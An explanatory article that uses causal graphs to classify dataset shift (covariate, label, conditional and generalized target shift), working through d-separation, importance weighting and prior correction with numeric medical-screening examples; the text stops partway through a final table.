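# How causal graphs classify dataset shift

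## Causal graphs, mechanisms and the test for a stable conditional

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a predictive model learns from and the data it is used on. The model takes features X (such as a patient's measurements or the pixels of an image) and predicts a label Y (such as a diagnosis or the name of the object pictured). The training data come from a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of every combination of features and label. The dataset has shifted if these probabilities are different when the model is in use. The standard guarantees of machine learning assume that every example, past and future, comes independently from one fixed distribution, so they do not apply under dataset shift. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of a vision system that normally recognizes cows but may miss one standing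 on a beach.

Such differences arise between hospitals, years, countries and sensors. Each setting that data come from is called an environment, or domain. Researchers also use "domain shift" and "distribution shift" to mean much the same thing as dataset shift.

Comparing two distributions can show an engineer that they differ, but often gives little guidance on what to do. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A model that predicts sepsis works well at the hospital that built it and fails at another. The inputs have visibly different distributions at the two sites, so the investigators reweight the data, a standard correction, but it barely helps. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, and the right response was to calibrate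 the measurements. A causal graph is a way to write down this kind of explanation in advance. It splits the process that generates the data into separate parts, so that investigators can identify where a shift occurs.

In a simple example, a disease (Y = 1) has a prevalence of 0.1, and a scan may show a certain sign (X = 1). The sign appears in 90 per cent of patients with the disease (a sensitivity of 0.9) and in 10 per cent of those without it (a false-positive rate of 0.1). Among 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and 90 of them show the sign, while 900 are healthy and 90 of them also show it. Half of the 180 patients with the sign are therefore ill, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.5. Of the 820 without the sign, 10 are ill, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) ≈ 0.012. A model that has learned these two probabilities predicts as well as the sign alone allows, as long as the environment does not change.

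### One mechanism per variable

Probability theory offers two ways to take this distribution apart:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y).

The first version uses the numbers 0.18 (how often the sign appears), 0.5 and 0.012. The second uses 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Both are exact, and within one environment there is no reason to prefer either. If the disease becomes more common while the scanner and the biology stay the same, all three numbers change in the first version, but only the disease's prevalence changes in the second. The second is more stable because it follows the order in which the data arise. A patient first has the disease or doesn't, and that affects whether the sign appears on the scan.

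A structural causal model (SCM) makes that order formal. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen define it as a set of assignments, one for each variable, together with a distribution over noise terms:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ).

Here PAᵢ is the set of parents of Xᵢ, its direct causes among the other variables, and Uᵢ is noise that covers everything the model leaves out. The symbol := marks an assignment, which cannot be solved backwards like an ordinary equation. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph. For the disease, let both noise terms be uniform between 0 and 1. Then Y := 1 if U_Y is below 0.1, and X := 1 if U_X is below 0.9 in an ill patient or below 0.1 in a healthy one. The graph is Y → X.

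The definition usually comes with two conditions. First, the graph has no cycles, so one can generate data by drawing all the noise and then computing the variables in order, causes before effects. Second, the noise terms are independent of each other. Schölkopf (2019) points out in *Causality for Machine Learning* that if they were dependent, some further variable would have to cause the dependence, and the graph would be missing a node. A common cause of two variables is called a confounder, and the graph should include it even when nobody has measured it.

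Under these conditions the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ).

Each factor is a mechanism, the conditional distribution of one variable given its direct causes. A mechanism combines the function fᵢ and the distribution of the noise Uᵢ, so a change in either is a change of mechanism. The mechanism of a variable without parents is its own distribution, which for the disease is the prevalence.

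The direction of the arrows generally has to come from knowledge about the world. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that, for two variables, the graphs X → Y, X ← Y and X ← Z → Y (with Z unobserved) can produce exactly the same set of joint distributions. Schölkopf gives the example of a web shop that recommends a laptop to a customer who is looking for a laptop rucksack. Owning either item is equally informative about the other, so we can't tell from the statistics alone that the laptop is the cause and that the recommendation makes no sense. Nor can we tell the direction of the arrow from a table of scans and diagnoses from one hospital.

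### A shift as a changed mechanism

In this formalism, an intervention modifies some assignments and leaves the rest unchanged. The best-known kind, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a constant and so cuts every arrow into it. A prediction method called graph surgery relies on this kind. Dataset shift seldom sets a variable to a constant. A new scanner, for example, changes how often the sign appears in ill and in healthy patients, rather than forcing it to one value for everybody. This is a soft intervention, which replaces one mechanism with another and keeps the arrows. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on learning causal graphs from experiments, defines the term this way, but *Causal inference amid missingness-specific independencies and mechanism shifts* (2025) also allows a soft intervention to give the variable new parents. The narrower definition suits dataset shift because it allows one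 graph to be used for all the environments.

An extra node S, the environment node, marks where the change happens: an arrow from S into a variable means that this variable's mechanism may differ between environments. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014), a study of when experimental findings carry over to a new population, formalizes this as a "selection diagram". For two SCMs that share a causal graph, the selection diagram keeps all the graph's arrows and adds an arrow Sᵢ → Vᵢ wherever the function fᵢ or the distribution of the noise Uᵢ might differ between the two. Leaving out an arrow from S is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it asserts that the two populations share the mechanism, while an arrow only permits a difference. If S points at every variable, nothing learned in one population carries over to the other.

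The name "selection diagram" is unfortunate because it suggests selection bias, a different kind of mismatch that arises when inclusion in the sample depends on the variables under study. Pearl and Bareinboim explicitly exclude that case. They also acknowledge that if the causal direction itself differs between two populations, the combined graph can contain a cycle and the simple notation no longer works.

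Researchers disagree on whether S is a random variable. Butler and colleagues number the environments (1 for data from before COVID-19, 2 for data from after) and put no probability distribution on the numbers, since it is rarely useful to ask how probable "after COVID-19" is. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) supports this approach, because it allows independence from S to simply mean that a conditional distribution is the same in every regime. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) treats such context variables as random, which is convenient for running ordinary independence tests on several pooled datasets. The choice makes no difference when reading stability off a known graph.

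A diagram with S pointing at one variable is informative only if one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen state this as the principle of independent causal mechanisms: changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. For example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland probably have different distributions of altitude, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same, so P(temperature | altitude) should carry over. Their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis adds that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms. Both the principle and the hypothesis are assumptions that can fail. If a hospital buys a more sensitive scanner because a disease has become more common, it links two mechanisms that the principle treats as independent. Butler and colleagues hold that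 shifts in healthcare affect several components at once more often than not, which is compatible with independence but counts against sparsity.

### Chains, forks and colliders

A change at one variable can alter the distributions of others, depending on the paths between them and on which variables one conditions on, or holds fixed.

Rain makes a road wet, and a wet road makes cars skid, so rain and skidding are correlated in the chain rain → wet road → skidding. But once we know the road is wet, whether rain or a street-cleaning truck wet it doesn't change the chance of skidding. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain removes the association between its ends.

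Countries that eat more chocolate per head win more Nobel prizes per head. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen suggest economic conditions as the common cause, since they drive both consumer spending and investment in science. This gives a fork, chocolate ← wealth → prizes. If wealth fully explains the correlation, chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes are independent among equally wealthy countries, so conditioning on the middle variable of a fork also removes the association.

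A collider is a common effect, as in A → C ← B. Conditioning on it does the opposite, making independent causes dependent. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed and C records whether at least one landed tails. The tosses are independent, but given that at least one landed tails, the probability that the first did is 2/3. Learning that the second landed heads raises this probability to 1, and learning that it landed tails lowers it to 1/2. Pearl and Bareinboim trace this phenomenon to the statistician Joseph Berkson's work of 1946. Conditioning on an effect of the collider, such as a light that tends to come on when there is a tail, can also make the causes dependent.

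These patterns combine into a criterion called d-separation. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every distribution the graph can generate.

### The test

Let Z be a set of candidate features for predicting Y. If Z d-separates S from Y, then P(Y | Z) is the same in every environment the diagram covers. It is a stable conditional, and a model that learns it in one environment can use it unchanged in another.

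The test is easier to apply than its definition suggests, because no arrow enters S, so every path from S begins with an arrow into some variable V whose mechanism may change. If the path continues from V to one of V's effects, V is the middle of a chain, and conditioning on V blocks the path. If it continues to one of V's causes, V is a collider, and conditioning on V opens the path. A feature with a changing mechanism is therefore safe to use for predicting variables downstream of it, at least along that path, but risky for predicting variables upstream.

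In an example from Butler and colleagues, smoking causes lung cancer, and lung cancer causes weight loss. When a health service widens its screening criteria, doctors catch more cancers early, and patients have lost less weight at diagnosis. The environment node S, here the screening policy, therefore points at weight loss. A model that predicts cancer from smoking alone passes the test, because weight loss is a collider on the only path from S to cancer and the model does not condition on it. Adding weight loss to the features opens the path S → weight loss ← cancer, and the model fails. Weight loss may be the better predictor in the training data, but accuracy is not part of the test.

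*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) works through a harder graph, where the task is again to predict lung cancer, now from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are at risk of heart disease, but the hospital does not record who smokes. Prescription policy varies between hospitals, so S points at aspirin. Conditioning on aspirin opens the path S → aspirin ← smoking → cancer. Conditioning on chest pain alone opens the same path, because chest pain is an effect of aspirin. The only stable set of recorded features is therefore the empty one, which leaves the model with only the prevalence of cancer.

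The answer would change if the hospital had recorded smoking. Smoking, aspirin and chest pain together d-separate S from cancer, because conditioning on smoking blocks the path that runs through it and conditioning on aspirin blocks S → aspirin → chest pain ← cancer. Removing aspirin from the set opens the second path. A variable that is harmful in one feature set can therefore be necessary in another, so features can't be classified as stable or unstable individually.

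The test is only as reliable as its causal diagram, and data from the two populations may not be enough to correct a wrong diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim describe applying the results of a Los Angeles study to New York, where language proficiency has a different distribution. New Yorkers may be older on average, or they may be the same age but acquire the skill earlier in life. If nobody measured age, the recorded variables cannot distinguish these explanations, even though they place S at different nodes and require different adjustments.

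### When the test fails

D-separation guarantees a stable conditional, but a conditional can also be stable when a path stays open, because effects along different routes can cancel. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a linear example. With its variables relabelled A, B and C, the equations are B := αA + U_B and C := βB − αβA + U_C. Substituting the first into the second gives C = βU_B + U_C, so A and C are independent even though A influences C along two routes.

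Shifts can also cancel each other out. Suppose that both the prevalence and the scanner change in the disease example, so that S points at both Y and X. If the prevalence doubles to 0.2, the sensitivity rises to 0.9625 and the false-positive rate rises to 0.240625, the sign becomes more than twice as common, but the two probabilities that the model has learned, 0.5 and 0.012, remain exactly right.

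Ruling out such coincidences requires a further assumption, faithfulness, which holds that the only independences in the distribution are those that d-separation implies. *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (2013) proves that, for discrete and for Gaussian variables, the unfaithful distributions have measure zero among all those that fit a graph, so parameters picked at random would almost never produce one. This result is less reassuring with finite data. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that the measured covariance differs from the true one, so a near-cancellation can look like an exact one, and near-cancellations do not have measure zero.

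An engineer who trusts the diagram and wants a safe feature set doesn't need to assume faithfulness, because if Z blocks every path between S and Y, P(Y | Z) is guaranteed to be stable. Someone who sees that P(Y | Z) looked the same in two hospitals and infers that no open path connects S to Y does need that assumption. Agreement between two hospitals is also weak evidence that P(Y | Z) will be the same in a third.

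### Causal and anticausal prediction

Even in the smallest graphs, with one feature variable and one label, the direction of the arrow decides what a model can rely on. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) named the two cases. Causal prediction goes from cause to effect (X → Y), as in predicting how a cell will splice a genomic sequence. The splicing machinery is plausibly much the same across species even where the sequences differ, so what a model learns about it in one species may hold in another. Anticausal prediction goes from effect to cause (Y → X) and is very common. When someone writes a 7, the intention produces a hand movement, the movement produces an image, and the classifier has to infer the intention from the image. Medical diagnosis from symptoms is also anticausal, but prognosis cannot be, because it concerns something that has yet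 to happen.

In the causal case, the quantity that the model estimates, P(Y | X), is itself a mechanism. In the anticausal case, the mechanisms are P(Y) and P(X | Y), and P(Y | X) depends on both through Bayes' rule. Schölkopf and colleagues show this asymmetry with a toy model in which X is Y plus independent noise, with Y and the noise both uniformly distributed. The average of X given Y is a straight line, but the average of Y given X is a bent curve whose shape depends heavily on the distribution of Y, so it changes whenever that distribution does.

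With S pointing at one variable or the other, this makes four graphs, and the test settles each of them.

| Graph | What differs between environments | Stable | Can change | Name of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S → X → Y | how common each value of the cause X is | P(Y \| X) | P(X), P(Y), P(X \| Y) | covariate shift |
| X → Y ← S | how Y responds to X | P(X) | P(Y), P(Y \| X), P(X \| Y) | target-mechanism shift |
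| S → Y → X | how common each label is | P(X \| Y) | P(Y), P(X), P(Y \| X) | label shift |
| Y → X ← S | how the label shows in the features | P(Y) | P(X), P(X \| Y), P(Y \| X) | conditional shift |

In the first graph, the only path from S to Y runs through X, and conditioning on X blocks it. When S points directly at Y, no choice of features can block the path. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that this also holds in larger graphs, so no stable feature set exists if the label's own mechanism varies. In the last graph, X is a collider between S and Y, so the distribution of Y is stable unless we condition on X.

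P(Y | X), which most classifiers estimate, survives in only one graph of the four, and in neither of the anticausal ones. The scan belongs to those. Writing π for the prevalence, a for the sensitivity and b for the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b),

which is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5 at the baseline. A change in the patients enters through π and a change in the scanner through a or b. Short of an exact cancellation, the 0.5 moves in both cases, but the numbers that stay fixed, and are therefore available for repairing the model, are different ones.

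## Covariate shift: the causes of the label change

Covariate shift is the case S → X → Y, in which P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. For example, it occurs when a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking is trained in a region with few smokers and used in one with many. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input feature, and some authors use "covariate shift" more loosely for any change in the inputs.

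P(Y | X) stays the same because the environment affects neither the function f nor the noise U_Y in the structural equation Y := f(X, U_Y). Among people with X = x, the label is f(x, U_Y), so its distribution depends only on f and on how U_Y is distributed among those people. Because U_Y is independent of X, it has the same distribution among them as in the whole population.

This argument needs two conditions besides the absence of an arrow from S to Y. First, X and Y must have no hidden common cause, because otherwise people with the same x could differ between environments in an unrecorded factor that affects Y. Second, if some features are effects of Y, their mechanisms must not change, because a feature with a changing mechanism would be a collider between S and Y. Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, point out that the usual covariate-shift assumption therefore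 contains a causal claim. Anyone who thinks an outside influence changed the features but left P(Y | X) unchanged has implicitly assumed that the label does not cause the features that changed. Nobody can check this assumption against data without labels from the new environment.

### Features on both sides of the label

Many prediction problems use causes and effects of the label together. A doctor who suspects a disease considers risk factors, such as smoking, and symptoms. Writing X_C for the causes and X_E for the effects, von Kügelgen and colleagues study the graph S → X_C → Y → X_E. The joint distribution in each environment is

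P(X_C, Y, X_E | S) = P(X_C | S) P(Y | X_C) P(X_E | Y),

and Bayes' rule gives

P(Y | X_C, X_E) = P(Y | X_C) P(X_E | Y) / Σ_y P(y | X_C) P(X_E | y).

The only factor that depends on S, P(X_C | S), has cancelled. The distribution of the label given all the features is therefore stable, even though some of those features are effects of the label.

Suppose that 10 per cent of smokers and 2 per cent of non-smokers have the disease, and that the scan still has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. A smoker whose scan shows the sign has the disease with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. For a non-smoker with the sign, the probability is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098) ≈ 0.16. Neither calculation uses the share of smokers in the population.

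If the model uses the scan but not smoking, the share of smokers matters. In a region where 20 per cent of people smoke, 25 per cent of those with the sign on their scan are ill. Where half the people smoke, 36 per cent are. The scan does not block the path S → smoking → disease, so a model that uses only the scan is subject to a change in prevalence, which is label shift. Recording a cause of the disease, such as smoking, can make an unstable prediction stable.

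Von Kügelgen and colleagues also assume that X_C has no direct effect on X_E, but note that covariate shift doesn't require this. If smoking itself produced the sign in some healthy people, P(X_E | Y, X_C) would replace P(X_E | Y) in the formula and would still be the same in every environment.

### A stable conditional and a simple model

Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a model trained in one environment may not work unchanged in another, even if P(Y | X) is the same in both. A method that learns from finite data may favour a simple function that fits well where training examples are common but poorly where they are rare. The model only approximates the true relationship between X and Y, and the best approximation depends on where it has to be accurate.

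Let X take the values 0, 1 and 2, and let Y = X² in every environment. In the training environment, called the source, the three values have shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. In the environment of use, called the target, the shares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. Least squares, which minimizes the average squared error, fits the straight line −0.21 + 1.63X to the source distribution. At X = 2, the line predicts 3.05, while the true label is 4. This error has little weight in the source average because only a tenth of the source examples have X = 2. The average squared error is 0.19 in the source and 0.49 in the target.

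The engineer may have no target labels, but can still estimate the target error from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. For any loss L,

E_target[L] = Σ p_target(x) P(y | x) L(x, y)
= Σ p_source(x) P(y | x) · [p_target(x) / p_source(x)] · L(x, y)
= E_source[w(X) L],

where the sums run over all x and y, and w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x) is the importance weight. The first line uses covariate shift, because it writes the target distribution with the same P(y | x) as the source. The second multiplies and divides by p_source(x). Training on the weighted loss therefore amounts, on average, to training on the target.

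Here the weights are 0.10/0.45 ≈ 0.22 at X = 0, 1 at X = 1 and 0.45/0.10 = 4.5 at X = 2. The weighted fit is the line −0.95 + 2.37X, which predicts 3.79 at X = 2 and has a target error of 0.19. Its source error would be high, at 0.49, because it fits poorly at X = 0. Neither line is the true relationship, and weighting only changes where the line is inaccurate.

With many features, p_source and p_target are unknown, but a classifier can estimate their ratio w(x) directly. An engineer trains it to tell source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. The odds it assigns to "target" at x then estimate w(x). In the example, the odds at X = 2 are 0.45 to 0.10, which again gives 4.5.

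### Missing support and large weights

The derivation divides by p_source(x), so every input that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, state the general form of this support condition, which is that the target distribution of X is absolutely continuous with respect to the source distribution. The source can include inputs that never occur in the target, because they get a weight of zero.

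Suppose the source contained only X = 0 and X = 1. The functions Y = X² and Y = X would both fit it perfectly, but they predict 4 and 2 at X = 2. Neither reweighting the source examples nor using a more flexible model would show which is right. P(Y | X) is still stable, but the source data contain no information about it at X = 2. The engineer needs target labels or outside knowledge of the function's shape.

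Even when the support condition holds, the weights can be so uneven that the fit becomes unstable. In a source sample of 20 examples, about two have X = 2, and together they carry around 45 per cent of the total weight. If the labels are noisy, an error in one of those two can shift the whole fitted line. About one in eight samples of this size contains no example with X = 2. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common measure of this loss of precision, and here it is about 40 per cent of the actual sample size.

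With continuous features, the problem can be much worse. If X is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 in the source and 2 in the target, the support condition holds, but the weight is ½ exp(3x²/8), which is about 15 at x = 3 and 200 at x = 4 and grows without limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate ratios that have no upper bound.

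One remedy is to raise the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1, which pulls them towards 1. For the straight line in the example, the trade-off looks like this:

| λ | Weights at X = 0, 1, 2 | Target error with unlimited data | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.49 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.47, 1, 2.12 | 0.25 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.22, 1, 4.5 | 0.19 | 40% |

The best λ depends on the size of the shift, the noise, the amount of data and how wrong the model is. Engineers usually know little about how wrong the model is, so Zhang and colleagues fit it at several values of λ and take a weighted average of the results, choosing the weights from the data.

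The causal graph can also make the weights easier to estimate. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that, in the mixed graph, weights on the causes alone are enough. If the share of smokers rises from 20 to 50 per cent, every smoker gets a weight of 2.5 and every non-smoker 0.625, regardless of their scans. The exact ratio over all the features would give the same weights, but it would be harder to estimate from limited data.

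Features that have nothing to do with Y cause a related problem. If such a feature changes between environments, including it in the weights makes them more uneven without correcting anything. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, calculate the effect in a toy model where each feature is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source and has density 1 + τ(2x − 1) in the target. With large samples, each irrelevant feature multiplies the part of the error that comes from limited data by 1 + τ²/3. For τ = 0.9, one such feature multiplies it by 1.27 and ten multiply it by almost 11. Their method learns a small set of features sufficient for predicting Y, then estimates weights on those alone.

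### When a flexible model needs no weights

If the engineer fits a quadratic instead of a line, it passes through all three points of the example, so the target error is zero with or without weights. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true P(Y | X). Zhang and colleagues show that for a well-specified linear model, every λ leads to the same coefficients as the data grow. The weights then have no bias to correct, and uneven weights usually just add variance.

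Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a stronger result for a broad class of models with a fixed number of parameters. Ordinary unweighted training on source data is minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst-case error by more than a constant factor. The excess error shrinks in proportion to

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

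apart from a logarithmic factor. Here n is the number of source examples, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much a typical source or target example reveals about the parameters. For a quadratic fitted to noisy labels in the example, the trace is the sum of the three weights, 5.72, while without a shift it would be 3, the number of coefficients. The shift therefore still nearly doubles the error due to noise, and importance weighting cannot undo this, because the source simply has few examples at X = 2.

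This also explains when unlabelled target inputs are useful. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) prove in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning* that these inputs do not improve prediction if X causes Y and the form of the model is known. The inputs show where the model must be accurate, which helps when fitting a straight line, but they contain no information about the label at any x. Effects of the label do contain such information. In the mixed graph, von Kügelgen and colleagues use unlabelled pairs of causes and effects to better estimate how Y links them. In simulations with few labels, this reduced classification errors more than importance weighting did.

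Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be "approximately" well specified. But a model that can represent the true function may not learn it. A neural network can fit every training example and still be wrong where examples are scarce. Ge and colleagues also cite a result for kernel regression, a flexible method without a fixed number of parameters, in which unweighted training is provably suboptimal under covariate shift.

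### Evidence from neural networks

A further difficulty is that weights may have no lasting effect on deep networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear influence on how often a network predicted "dog". On average, 82 per cent of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78 per cent of models that differed only in their random starting point.

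A likely reason the weights lose their effect is that a network that classifies every training example correctly has no mistakes to trade off against each other. For linear classifiers on separable data, earlier theory showed that training approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. This boundary depends on where the examples lie, so counting one of them 256 times doesn't move it. Penalizing large parameters (L2 regularization) restored some of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. The weights in those experiments depended on the class, as for label shift, but the margin argument applies equally to weights that depend on X.

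Recent work, again on class imbalance rather than covariate shift, supports the distinction between early and late training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. The weighted network learned to tell all four apart by about step 70, while the unweighted one didn't separate the two rare digits until step 183. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training eventually reach the same solution.

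Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, report a gain at a larger scale. They trained a new version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on a general collection of captioned images. They used an existing CLIP model to weight each image according to how well it matched a prompt such as "A photo of pets". On a standard set of pet photographs, the model trained with weights was 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the one trained without them after four to six passes through the data. To avoid numerical overflow, they scaled the logarithm of the weights down about tenfold, which amounts to λ ≈ 0.1. The experiment therefore supports mild weighting when training is short, but doesn't show whether the advantage would last.

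Jiao and colleagues report mixed results. On one synthetic dataset, weights on the original features reduced accuracy from 84.8 to 81.6 per cent, while weights on the learned features raised it to 91.1. On real photographs from four collections, their full method was more accurate than ordinary unweighted training when both started from random parameters. When both started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, unweighted training was more accurate on three of the four targets. On one of those three, it reached 95.8 per cent, compared with 85.9 for the full method. Pretraining alone had raised the accuracy of unweighted training on that target from 59.2 per cent, a larger gain than the full method achieved over unweighted training on any target. The two procedures differ in more than the weights, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not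 established covariate shift between the collections. One reason to doubt it is that, in the causal graph, the object in a photograph causes the pixels, so P(Y | X) need not be stable.

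## Label shift and generalized target shift: the label or its effects change

In label shift, the causal graph is S → Y → X, so P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and, in medical imaging, prevalence shift. An outbreak, for example, raises the share of ill patients without changing how the illness affects a scan. A study that recruits patients by diagnosis creates the same pattern through selection.

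Under label shift, P(X | Y) stays the same for the same reason that P(Y | X) does under covariate shift, with X and Y swapped. The distribution of scans from ill patients is therefore the same everywhere, and so is the distribution of scans from healthy patients. But a classifier estimates P(Y | X), which also depends on how common the illness is.

Suppose the prevalence in the running example rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the hospital keeps its scanner. Of 1,000 patients, 500 are now ill, and 450 of them show the sign, as do 50 of the 500 healthy patients. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is therefore 450/500 = 0.9, up from 0.5. Among the 500 patients without the sign, 50 are ill, so their risk has risen from 0.012 to 0.1. A model trained before the rise still outputs the old probabilities and understates the risk of patients without the sign about eightfold.

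### Correcting for a new prevalence

Bayes' rule gives the repair. Writing S for the source environment and T for the target as subscripts, and using P_T(x | y) = P_S(x | y),

P_T(y | x) = P_S(x | y) P_T(y) / P_T(x)
= P_S(y | x) · [P_T(y) / P_S(y)] · [P_S(x) / P_T(x)].

The last factor is the same for every label, so it disappears when we rescale the probabilities to add up to one:

P_T(y | x) = w(y) P_S(y | x) / Σ_y′ w(y′) P_S(y′ | x), with w(y) = P_T(y) / P_S(y).

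This is the prior correction. In the example, w is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for ill patients and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for healthy ones. For a patient with the sign, the old probabilities of being ill and healthy were both 0.5. Multiplying them by w gives 2.5 and 0.28, and dividing by their sum gives a new probability of illness of 2.5/2.78 ≈ 0.9.

With two labels, the correction multiplies every patient's odds of being ill by the same number, here 9, so it doesn't change how patients rank by risk. A hospital that uses the model only to decide whom to examine first doesn't need the correction, but one that treats everyone above a fixed probability does.

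The correction works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 30 per cent of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.3 are positive, and likewise for every other value. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, point out that a classifier calibrated at one prevalence is generally miscalibrated at another. The engineer should therefore calibrate on source data before applying the correction. Retraining with each example weighted by w(y) is an alternative, but class weights of this kind had no lasting effect on Byrd and Lipton's networks.

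Every label that occurs in the target must also occur in the source, as inputs must under covariate shift. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) considers environments that don't share all their labels. Reweighting the source can't help with labels that occur only in the target, so the paper just groups them into a single unknown class.

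### Estimating the new prevalence

The correction requires P_T(Y), but the engineer often has only unlabelled target data. Counting the classifier's positive predictions gives a biased estimate. Even at the original hospital, 18 per cent of patients show the sign but only 10 per cent are ill.

The engineer can remove this bias using the classifier's confusion matrix C, measured on labelled source data held back from training. The entry C_ij is the probability that the classifier predicts label i when the true label is j. Label shift leaves these probabilities unchanged, because a prediction depends only on X. Let q be the share of target predictions for each label and p the unknown label shares. Then q = Cp, so p = C⁻¹q. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) calls this the black-box shift estimator, since it can use any classifier. If half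 of the target patients show the sign, then 0.5 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so the prevalence π is 0.5. In general π = (q − b)/(a − b), where a is the sensitivity, b the false-positive rate and q the share of patients with the sign. Dividing by a − b magnifies sampling error in q, so the estimate becomes useless when the classifier barely distinguishes the labels and a − b is close to zero.

Expectation-maximization (EM) is the other common approach. It starts from the source prevalence, corrects each target patient's probability, averages the results to get a new prevalence and repeats. In the example, the estimate goes from 0.10 to 0.26, 0.40 and 0.46 and converges to 0.5. EM finds the prevalence that makes the target features most probable. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives theoretical support for earlier observations that this maximum-likelihood estimate is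 robust. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes updating the prevalence one example at a time and reports more accurate estimates than EM on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (everyday objects).

Unlabelled data help here because the features are effects of the label. Wu and colleagues show that, under their regularity conditions, the excess error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of unlabelled target examples.

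### Label shift within groups

Label shift is an assumption about all the features together, and it fails if one of them causes the label and the disease rate changes unevenly across its values. In the earlier population, 20 per cent of people smoke, and 10 per cent of smokers and 2 per cent of non-smokers have the disease. Suppose the rate rises to 30 per cent among smokers and stays the same among non-smokers. The overall prevalence goes from 0.036 to 0.076, and a single prior correction multiplies everyone's odds by 2.2. For people with the sign on their scan, the corrected probability is 0.69 for smokers and 0.29 for non-smokers, but the true values are 0.79 and 0.16.

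*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) models this situation by assuming that the label's distribution given some of the features, here smoking, can change, while the distribution of the remaining features given the label and those features stays the same. This amounts to correcting the prior separately for each group.

González and colleagues tested prevalence estimators on several types of shift that they created. Many methods that worked well under label shift did poorly under the others, and none was robust to all of them. An estimator that assumes label shift will usually return a prevalence even when the assumption is false, and the estimate alone does not reveal the mistake.

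### When the effects change too

Conditional shift is the case Y → X ← S, in which P(X | Y) changes but P(Y) does not, as when a hospital replaces its scanner. In medical imaging, cases where the disease itself looks different have a separate name, manifestation shift. In generalized target shift, both P(Y) and P(X | Y) change. The terms conditional shift and generalized target shift come from *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2013), which uses causal background knowledge to decide which situation applies.

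This knowledge is necessary because unlabelled data often can't decide. Suppose the scan shows the sign in 35 per cent of target patients. The only constraint is

πa + (1 − π)b = 0.35,

which is one equation with three unknowns. Here are three of its solutions:

| What changed | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Risk with the sign | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the prevalence (label shift) | 0.3125 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
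| the prevalence and the scan (generalized target shift) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
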